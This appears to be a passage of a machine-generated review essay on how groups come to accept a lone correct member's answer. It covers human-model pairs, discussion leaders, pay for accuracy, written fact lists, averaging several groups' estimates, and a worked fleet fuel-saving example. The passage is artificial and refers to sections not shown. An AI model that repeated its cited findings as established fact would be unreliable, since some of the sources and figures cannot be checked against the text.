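| A student and a model | Stronger partner | 76.8% | 82.7% | 8.0 |

In the mixed pairs, the stronger partner was usually the model, GPT-4 Turbo. On 106 of the 561 questions, the stronger partner had low confidence and was right 25% of the time, while the weaker partner was right 67%. If the stronger partner deferred on just those questions, accuracy would rise by 8 points. In the student trios, lone dissenters who gave the highest confidence rating were right in 20 of 28 cases. Among the pairs of models, the weaker model wasn't more accurate at any level of confidence, so the stronger model had no good rule for when to defer.

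A mix is therefore useful when its members know different things, one member is unsure on the questions it is likely to get wrong, and another is more reliable on those questions. But this explains only a small part of why some groups gained more than others. Across 56 separate groups, using the measure reduced the squared error in predicting their gains by 9%. The four settings also differed in their questions, languages and answer formats.

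The evidence that discussion helped is strongest for the student trios. Their members' average accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, while students who answered twice without talking stayed at about 77%. In the mixed pairs, students chose which questions to discuss and mostly picked ones on which they and the model disagreed. On other questions, where they saw the model's answer without a proper discussion, their accuracy still rose from 77% to 91%, so some of the improvement in the mixed pairs might have come from seeing the answers alone. Deferring to the model did not always help. In one conversation, a student gave up her right answer for the wrong answer of a fully confident model, and ended up more confident than before.

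## Tests of ways to help groups accept a correct answer

A group may reject a correct answer for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. A good chair can get a quiet member to speak, but that won't help listeners who can't follow her argument. A clearer proof might help them, but not if she never presents it or they have already made up their minds.

### Getting the correct member to speak and hold on

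The only person in a group who has the right answer may keep quiet, or may state it once and then drop it. The oldest remedy is a discussion leader who makes sure the others hear her out. Maier (1967), in *Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving*, describes work he published with Solem in 1952. In groups without a leader, minority opinions had little influence on the solution, even when correct. A leader could improve the result by protecting the person with the minority view and giving her more opportunity to influence the others. Maier does not report how large the improvement was.

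He says protecting dissenters is safe because a minority view has influence only when the facts favor it. This seems too optimistic, and it fits poorly with his observation that a vocal minority can get a solution adopted by pushing it hard. A chair who protects dissenters will sometimes protect a stubborn person who is wrong. The group then has to check the answer, so this remedy should work best on problems where members can do that.

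Leaders can also do harm. Maier found that they lowered the quality of decisions when they used their position to promote their own views. Richey and Brosnan found that having a leader helped groups when the leader was right and hurt them when the leader was wrong. In another experiment, the researchers gave leaders a correct or an incorrect solution beforehand and told them to act in an authoritarian or a democratic way. Groups with authoritarian leaders did best when the leader had the correct solution and worst when the leader had the incorrect one. Groups with democratic leaders fell in between and did about equally well with either solution. Since leaders usually can't be sure that they are right, the democratic style seems the better choice.

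A chair who goes further and takes the dissenter's side may not make her answer more popular. *When leaders are in the numerical majority or minority* reports two experiments in which people read about a team solving a problem. A leader's support made a majority's solution more popular, but not a minority's. Support for the minority did make participants think more favorably of a better solution that the leader hadn't mentioned, perhaps because the unusual alliance made them think harder. The participants weren't in the team themselves, but the result suggests that a chair should get the dissenter a hearing instead of endorsing her.

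Paying people more for a right answer might also help, since they should try harder to find it. Researchers tested this with groups of four students, who had to decide which of three companies was the best investment. One member read all 95 facts, which favored company A. The other three read selections that favored B. Nobody knew that one member had more information. The groups handed in their materials, talked for up to 15 minutes, and then gave each company a probability of being the best, with the three adding up to 100%.

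Some groups gave a joint answer, and in others each member answered separately. In both kinds of group, some students received a fixed reward, while others received a larger reward for a better answer. The researchers analyzed the 50 groups in which only the fully informed member initially favored A.

| How members decided | Fixed reward: chance given to A | Pay for accuracy: chance given to A |
|---|---|---|
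| Together | 29% | 32% |
| Separately, after talking | 37% | 23% |

Among groups that decided together, those paid for accuracy talked for about 14 minutes instead of 8 and mentioned 15 instead of 6 of the 29 facts that only one member knew. But the extra facts hardly changed the decision. None of these groups did well, since a group that knew nothing could have given each company 33%.

Among members who decided separately, paying for accuracy made the fully informed ones less confident in A. After the discussion, they gave A an average chance of 38%, compared with 57% when the reward was fixed. None of them argued against A in the first half of the discussion. In the second half, those paid for accuracy devoted 29% of their argument to opposing A, compared with 1% for those with a fixed reward.

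The researchers think these students wanted to be right but hadn't heard enough to discover that they knew more than the others, so they assumed the majority must be right. This wasn't foolish given what they knew, since three people with apparently equal information disagreed with them and they now had a financial reason to take that seriously. Telling the informed member that she had all the facts might have helped more than paying her, but the experiment didn't test this. The payments were also weak incentives, because a coin toss decided whether a student's payment depended on her answer or was random.

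In each of six pairs, one student had all the facts and favored A, while the other had only a selection and favored B. Five of the pairs gave A the highest chance in the end. If each of three listeners were as easy to persuade as those partners, and decided independently, the earlier voting model predicts that a lone correct member would persuade more than 90% of groups of four. The actual groups succeeded far less often. Six pairs are very few, but the listeners in the groups probably kept one another from changing their minds. A dissenter might therefore do better to talk to one colleague before the meeting than to face all three at once, though the experiment did not test this.

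### Making the answer easier to check

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman took rubber from the rocket's seals to a meeting of the commission investigating the accident. He squeezed it in a clamp and put it in ice water. When he released it, it stayed squashed, so a cold seal could not have closed a gap in time. The University of Kansas uses this as an example of demonstrability. Engineers had already worried about the seals before the launch, so Feynman mainly helped non-engineers see the problem for themselves.

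*The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*, by Meikle and four coauthors, describes a way to measure how well ordinary teams meet the conditions for demonstrability. The researchers wrote 42 statements about a group, such as that it "had a shared understanding of what we were trying to do". About 200 people rated how well each statement fitted the conditions, and the researchers kept the best 12. About 200 other people then used these 12 to rate a team they had worked in.

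Meikle suggests that companies use the 12 statements to find their teams' weak points. This is reasonable, but building a questionnaire doesn't show that using it improves decisions. To test that, researchers would have to give some teams their scores, withhold them from others, and compare how often each set of teams adopted a correct answer. Members' ratings can also mislead, because a group that has wrongly agreed on 10 cents for the ball may report an excellent shared understanding when nobody in it has noticed the mistake.

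Writing information down has better support. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* tested this with individuals working on hidden profiles, the tasks in which each member's facts point to the wrong option. People who listed and organized all the information about the options were more likely to identify both the best and the worst one than people who did neither. Sorting the facts further, by favorability or by novelty, made no difference. So a group probably doesn't need an elaborate form, as long as it writes down all the information.

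This helped even though each person decided alone, so a list must do more than get people to share what they know. It may help them remember facts that go against their first choice, or make those facts harder to dismiss. The most striking evidence for groups is how well students in the study by Lightle and colleagues did with their notes, though they also knew from a payment rule what each fact was worth. A hiring committee can't learn from a complete list how much a bad reference should count, but its members will at least be arguing about the same facts.

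### Keeping a wrong first choice from hardening

Maier and a colleague, Hoffman, scored each solution raised in a discussion by subtracting the number of unfavorable comments from the number of favorable ones. Groups chose the first solution to reach a score of 15 about 85% of the time, whatever its quality. Better solutions raised after that had little chance of serious consideration.

People praise a solution that they have already decided to adopt, so the score may be a result of the decision and not its cause. It therefore doesn't establish that a group should avoid early praise. Two other findings are more direct evidence for delay. Maier cites experiments in which leaders got better solutions, and more acceptance of them, by keeping the group on the problem for longer before it turned to solutions. Faulmüller and colleagues found that students chose better if they read every list of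 facts before naming a favorite. Those students worked alone, so the finding supports delaying a private choice but doesn't show how much a group would gain from it.

However, if nobody commits to an answer before the discussion, the group can't tell which answers its members would have reached independently. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) studied the 500 online chats about the four cards and counted how many different selections each group's members had made beforehand. Groups with more variety improved more, whether or not anyone had started with the correct answer. Larger groups also improved more, but size didn't help predict improvement once the researchers accounted for the variety of first answers. Improvement was only weakly correlated with the length of the chat (0.10) and more strongly with the number of different solutions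 mentioned (0.28).

These are correlations, and part of the pattern may be trivial, because a group whose members all start with the right cards has no variety and no room to improve. But variety was also related to improvement in the groups with no correct member, where this explanation doesn't apply.

An experiment with hidden profiles points the same way. Groups whose members all preferred the same wrong option hardly ever found the best one. Groups that disagreed found it more often, even when every member's first preference was wrong, and did better still when someone had preferred the best option from the start. A single dissenter helped as much as having every member prefer a different option. Disagreement seems to have helped mainly by making the discussion more intense. Stasser and Titus had found no such benefit when groups were split between two wrong candidates, so the benefit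 is not certain.

For a calculation, it is probably worth having members write down their first answers privately before the meeting. They may become attached to those answers, but a decisive check can still overturn them. For a choice that depends on weighing many facts, gathering the facts first seems better. In either case, members should be able to write "not sure". Girard's students learned more if they began unsure than if they began wrong, but no experimenter had assigned them to be unsure, so their uncertainty may not have been the cause.

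Maier and Hoffman had groups reopen a decision by asking their untrained leaders to get a second solution. The second solution tended to be better than the first. Maier thought this was because the most dominant member had already won his point with the first solution and so stopped dominating. But the groups had also spent more time on the problem by then, which could have helped even if the same member still dominated.

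This somewhat supports the custom of asking a group, at a later meeting, what it would do if it had to choose something else. A week's break might make members less attached to their first answer, but they should bring their original notes because they will have forgotten some of the facts.

### Averaging several groups when nobody can settle the question

When group members can't check one another's answers and have no time to learn how, they can combine their estimates, if the answer is a number, instead of arguing until somebody gives in. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested a version of this on 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires, in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*.

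A speaker on a stage asked eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and everyone wrote down an estimate. Groups of five then had one minute each to agree on answers to four of the questions. Afterwards, everyone answered all eight again alone. The main analysis used 280 groups (1,400 people) with complete answers.

The average of just four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. One group's answer, however, was no better than the average of five people who hadn't talked. To see why several groups do so much better than one, suppose that estimates are off by *b* on average because of a mistake that people share, and that they also vary around that average with a standard deviation of *s*. The typical error of the average of *n* independent estimates is then

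> √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

With more estimates the second term shrinks toward zero, but the first stays the same. Suppose that for individuals *b* is 10 and *s* is 20. Five of them have a typical error of 13.4, and 1,400 have one of 10.0, so beyond a certain point more people add almost nothing. Now suppose that discussion reduces the shared mistake to 4, and that different groups' answers vary by 14. One group has a typical error of 14.6, but four groups have one of 8.1. I have invented

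 these numbers, but the real groups showed the same pattern. Their answers had less shared error than the average of their members' first estimates, and different groups moved in different directions.

The extra time to think doesn't explain the improvement. On the four questions that groups hadn't discussed, averaging the second estimates reduced the error by less than 3%. Navajas and colleagues also repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students, and four groups of students together were more accurate than the average of the entire crowd in the auditorium. The students rated sharing arguments and reasoning together highest when asked how they had reached agreement. The result therefore held for new people, but the students discussed the same four questions as the crowd, so the repeat didn't test whether it holds for new questions.

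In *How to Make Better Forecasts and Decisions*, Armstrong argues against using face-to-face meetings for forecasts at all. An experiment by Sniezek, described in Collins's *Improving deliberation*, gives some support for this view. Discussing forecasts until the group agreed reduced the error by only 0.8% compared with averaging members' forecasts, while anonymous rounds of estimates without a meeting reduced it by 2.3%. Using one member's forecast as the group's worked best, reducing the error by 7.5%, although the groups' best members did better still (11.6%). These results are consistent with those of Navajas and colleagues, who also found little benefit from one group's answer, but did find a benefit from combining the answers of groups that hadn't heard one another.

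Averaging fails when most people make the same mistake and discussion doesn't correct it. If 80% of people say that the ball costs 10 cents and 20% say 5, the average is 9 cents however large the group is, and that is wrong too. Karadzhov and colleagues point out that combining judgments removes errors only if people make different ones. Averaging is therefore a poor way to handle a lone dissenter with a proof, because it treats her answer as one more noisy estimate.

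### A team of four with one dissenting calculation

Suppose a company can afford to replace either its 20 trucks or its 20 cars, at the same cost. The new trucks would get 14 miles per gallon instead of 12, and the new cars 40 instead of 30. Three members of a four-person team want to replace the cars because the cars would gain 10 miles per gallon and the trucks only 2. The fourth has worked out how much fuel each vehicle would use in a year of 10,000 miles.

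| | Gallons now | Gallons after | Gallons saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One truck | 833 | 714 | 119 |
| One car | 333 | 250 | 83 |

Before the discussion, each member should write down an answer, the calculation behind it, any figures it assumes, and whether she is unsure. Three of the members will write little more than "10 is more than 2". The chair should then ask the dissenter to go through her table line by line, without revealing the chair's own view.

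Each of the other three should check the division herself with a calculator. She should also test her own answer the same way, by working out how many gallons the 10 extra miles per gallon would save. Otherwise she may be unable to choose between the two answers, as the children were with the stamp problem.

The second is the assumption that cars and trucks drive equally far. Arithmetic can't confirm it, so whoever keeps the mileage records should look it up. If the cars drive at least 43% farther than the trucks, the majority's choice is right, though not for the reason they gave. After both checks, everyone should answer again in private before the team decides.

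An outside check of the division would be a waste of money. But suppose the mileage records are missing, and a consultant would charge $1,500 to reconstruct them. Let *p* be the chance that the team's current choice is wrong, *d* the chance that the consultant would discover this in time, and *L* the cost of the mistake. If the consultant never talks the team out of a right answer, the check is worth its price *c* when

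> *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If the team now favors the trucks but the cars actually drive 20,000 miles a year each, choosing the trucks would waste about $3,800 a year with fuel at $4 a gallon, or $19,000 over five years. If the consultant has an 80% chance of discovering this, hiring her makes sense as long as the team sees at least a 10% chance that the cars drive that far. The members should estimate that chance after hearing the dissenter, because three people who share a mistake will tend to underestimate it.

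No experiment described here tested this whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Write down answers separately before talking | Inferred from the link between varied first answers and improvement |
| Allow "not sure" | Inferred from people who chose to say it |
| Have the chair protect the dissenter's turn to speak | Tested, according to Maier |
| Keep all the facts on a written list | Tested with individuals, and with groups that had notes |
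| Show every step of the calculation | Tested with individual readers of the marriage puzzle |
| Put one's own answer through the same test | Inferred from the stamp problem |
| Answer again in private before deciding | Inferred from groups whose members privately disagreed with the joint answer |
| Ask for a second solution later | Tested within one session, where extra time may explain the benefit |
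| Pay for an outside check | Inferred from the arithmetic above |
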